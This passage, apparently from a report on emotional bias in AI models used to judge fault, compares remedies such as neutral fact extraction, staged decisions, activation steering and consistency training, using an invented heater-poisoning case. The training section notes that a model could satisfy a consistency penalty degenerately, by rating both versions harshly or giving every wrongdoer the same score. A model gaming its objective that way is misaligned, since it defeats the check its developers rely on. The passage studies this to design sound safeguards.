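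An instruction to set sympathy aside may also miss sympathy's indirect effects. *Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like* points out that such instructions treat emotion as a direct influence on the verdict, but research shows that it also changes how jurors understand the case. A vivid account of Keller's night might lead a model to interpret "he was busy" as callousness, then apply the law correctly to a man it has misjudged.

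### Extracting the facts

Another approach is to stop the judge from reading the vivid text. One model, the extractor, lists the facts in neutral language, and another judges only that list. From the version that describes Keller waking in the dark, the extractor might produce:

> On 1 March, Keller told Brandt that the heater was working badly. Brandt promised to repair it that week, but he was busy and put it off. Neither knew about the gas. On 13 March, the gas poisoned Keller. She had a headache, feared dying, spent three days in hospital and recovered fully.

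If the plain version produces the same list, the judge can't treat the two differently except by chance. There is a parallel in people, since Salerno's colour photographs raised convictions but the black-and-white ones did not. Both sets contained the same information relevant to the verdict, according to CONCEPT Professional Training's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone*.

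Vividness is harder to remove from text than colour is from a photograph, because emotional wording can also carry relevant facts. Suppose that on 1 March Keller had written to Brandt, "My head pounds every night in that room and I'm terrified to sleep there." An extractor told to remove emotion might reduce this to "Keller reported a problem with the heater". The list would omit the headaches, which gave Brandt a reason to suspect gas, and the judge would blame him too little. If the extractor also dropped the fear of dying on 13 March, a judge setting compensation would overlook part of the loss.

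The extractor may also be biased, because it reads the vivid account. It might write that Brandt "ignored" the complaint instead of "put off" the repair, or call the poisoning "severe". The judge couldn't check those words without the original account. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's neutral third-person retellings changed 27.3% of verdicts on fault, though part of that came from a change in the question, so we can't assume that neutral rewriting leaves verdicts unchanged.

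An operator can reduce these risks by making the extractor quote every statement that one party made to the other before the harm. The parties can also correct the list, as they already can with the summaries that the American Arbitration Association's tool prepares. Running the extractor on matched pairs would show whether its word choice depends on how vivid the original is.

### Deciding in stages

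A judge could also decide fault before reading the impact evidence. In the heater case, the operator would first give the model the lease, the complaint of 1 March, the reason for the delay and the bare medical outcome. The model would rate how much Brandt was at fault, and the operator would save the rating. In a separate conversation, the operator would then give the model Keller's account and ask about compensation. The model couldn't revise the fault rating at that stage. Capital trials follow a similar order, since the jury decides guilt before it hears victim impact evidence.

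This is the surest protection if the file divides cleanly, because text the model has not read can't affect its answer. But the file can be hard to divide. Keller's fear on the night of the poisoning belongs in the second stage, while fear she reported to Brandt beforehand belongs in the first. Somebody has to sort the file, which can reintroduce the errors of extraction.

Scoring each element separately is less strict. The model would answer in separate conversations whether the delay caused the poisoning, what Brandt knew, whether he had a duty to repair the heater and whether he could have done so sooner. A fixed rule would combine the answers. Vividness could still affect the answers, as Alicke's theory predicts for people, but the operator could see which ones. For example, the operator could see if the rating of Brandt's knowledge rose between versions that describe the same knowledge,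 which a single overall rating would not show.

The operator could instead have the model judge both the original and a neutral version, then refer the case to a person if the labels differ. In the invented test results used earlier, the label differed between the vivid and plain versions in 30 of 200 cases, and between two readings of the plain version in 16. Roughly half of the referrals would therefore come from noise. Asking about each version several times and comparing the most common answers would remove many of those unnecessary referrals. The reviewer should read the neutral version and record a judgment before seeing the original, since vivid descriptions can influence people too.

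The two versions need separate conversations. Raiyan found that showing models both causes at once roughly halved the effect, but much of the preference evidently remained, since Rokia received $2.47 and the general fund $1.28 when the models had to split $5 between them.

### Steering the model's internal activity

Sauter and Schirmer, who found that vivid suffering made models more willing to break moral rules, tried to remove that response from Llama 3.1 8B by activation steering. They recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each prompt and subtracted its activity on the plain dilemma from its activity on the vivid one. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to dilemmas where the vivid text had raised the probability of breaking the rule by more, and no weight to those where it had not raised it:

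> direction = weighted average of (activity on vivid version − activity on plain version)
>
> steered activity = original activity + α × direction

After each change, they rescaled the activity to its original overall size. A negative α weakens the response to suffering and a positive α strengthens it. On 32 dilemmas left out of the calculation, reducing α from 0 to −5 pushed the average shift below zero. At −5, describing suffering therefore made the model less willing to break the rule than the plain text did. An instruction to ignore the emotional context lowered the shift by less, but the goal is a shift of zero, not the lowest possible shift. The advantage of steering over an instruction is that an operator can tune α.

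The steered model scored one to three percentage points lower on tests of knowledge, language and ethics. Some of the vivid texts used to find the direction also added facts, such as evidence that the hostages were alive, so subtracting the direction may also weaken the model's response to relevant facts. The method has been shown to work on this task in only one small model, which was choosing an action rather than assigning blame.

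In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to models that score answers from 1 to 10. They added cues that should not matter, such as a note that most reviewers had found an answer unhelpful, and identified the directions in which these cues shifted the internal activity of three open models. Adding the direction for a negative cue to a model's activity while it scored a clean answer lowered the score, as the cue itself did. Subtracting that direction while the model scored an answer marked down because of the cue brought the score close to normal, and worked better than rewriting the text to remove the cue. Random changes of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect.

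Xu and colleagues present this as a test of what causes the bias, not as a ready-made remedy. They tested the subtraction on answers whose scores a cue had lowered, so the result does not show how it would affect answers the judge had scored fairly. Each kind of cue also had its own direction, and subtracting one cue's direction to correct for another had less than half the effect of subtracting the matching one, so a correction for reviewers' opinions would probably not remove the effect of describing a victim's terror. Steering had almost nothing to correct for the cue that worsened an answer's tone, because that cue lowered Llama's scores by only 0.07 points, compared with 1.56 for the reviewers' note.

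Their work may be more useful for deciding which cases a person should review. A simple predictor based on the internal directions estimated whether a cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. Given one answer whose score fell that much and one whose score did not, it would rank the pair correctly about 82% of the time on subjects it had not seen in training, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text and 50% for guessing. An operator could train a similar predictor on vivid and plain cases, but only for a model whose internal activity is accessible, which excludes most commercial models.

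### Training on matched pairs

A developer could instead train the model to answer both versions of a case alike. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones. The developer would add a penalty for each gap:

> new loss = usual loss + k × (vivid score − plain score)²

If the model rates Brandt's blame at 54 after the vivid text and 50 after the plain one, the penalty is 16k, where the constant k sets how much the gap matters relative to everything else.

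The penalty is also zero if the model rates both versions at 54, or gives every wrongdoer 50 whatever happened. Training therefore needs pairs of cases that deserve different scores, such as a landlord who knew about the gas and one who did not. It also needs a reliable target score for the plain versions, because otherwise the model could become consistent by giving both versions the harsher rating. The developer should test the model on new kinds of case, because a model trained only on added sentences about fear might still assign more blame when a case describes grief.

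### Real harm, accuracy and the defendant's story

A judge that ignores vivid accounts may also understand harm less well. Bandes and Salerno argue that an emotional response can help people assess the value of evidence, such as whether a photograph adds anything to a medical examiner's testimony. It is unclear whether models benefit similarly, but a model steered to disregard Keller's fear would be poorly suited to setting compensation, because her fear is part of the loss. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a system for legal use may need to respond less strongly to context than a personal assistant. Operators should therefore limit steering to the decision on fault.

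A remedy can also reduce accuracy on ordinary cases, since it applies to every file, not only those with vivid accounts. If vividness changes few verdicts, an extractor that often omits a relevant warning could cause more mistakes than it prevents. Operators can check for this by running the remedy on plainly described cases with agreed answers and counting the new errors on cases the original judge got right.

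Flattening only the victim's account can bias the score in the defendant's favour. In the invented scores used earlier, blame averaged 50 in the plain version, 54 when the victim's account was vivid and 49 when the defendant's was. If the two effects add up, a file in which both people describe their terror scores 53. Flattening both accounts returns the score to 50, while flattening only the victim's lowers it to 49. This 1-point error is smaller than the original 3-point error, but it would recur in every similar case.

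Leaving the defendant's account vivid could help or harm the defendant, depending on the model. In Wu's simulated juries, statements from the defendant made Gemini 3 Flash more lenient on average, but made most of the 20 models harsher. Treating both accounts alike avoids this problem, provided the extractor keeps the facts in each. For the woman accused of stabbing her partner, the extractor can cut "I was terrified" from the description of the scene, but it has to keep the fact that he came at her with a bottle. It also has to keep her fear if her self-defence claim legally depends on what she believed.
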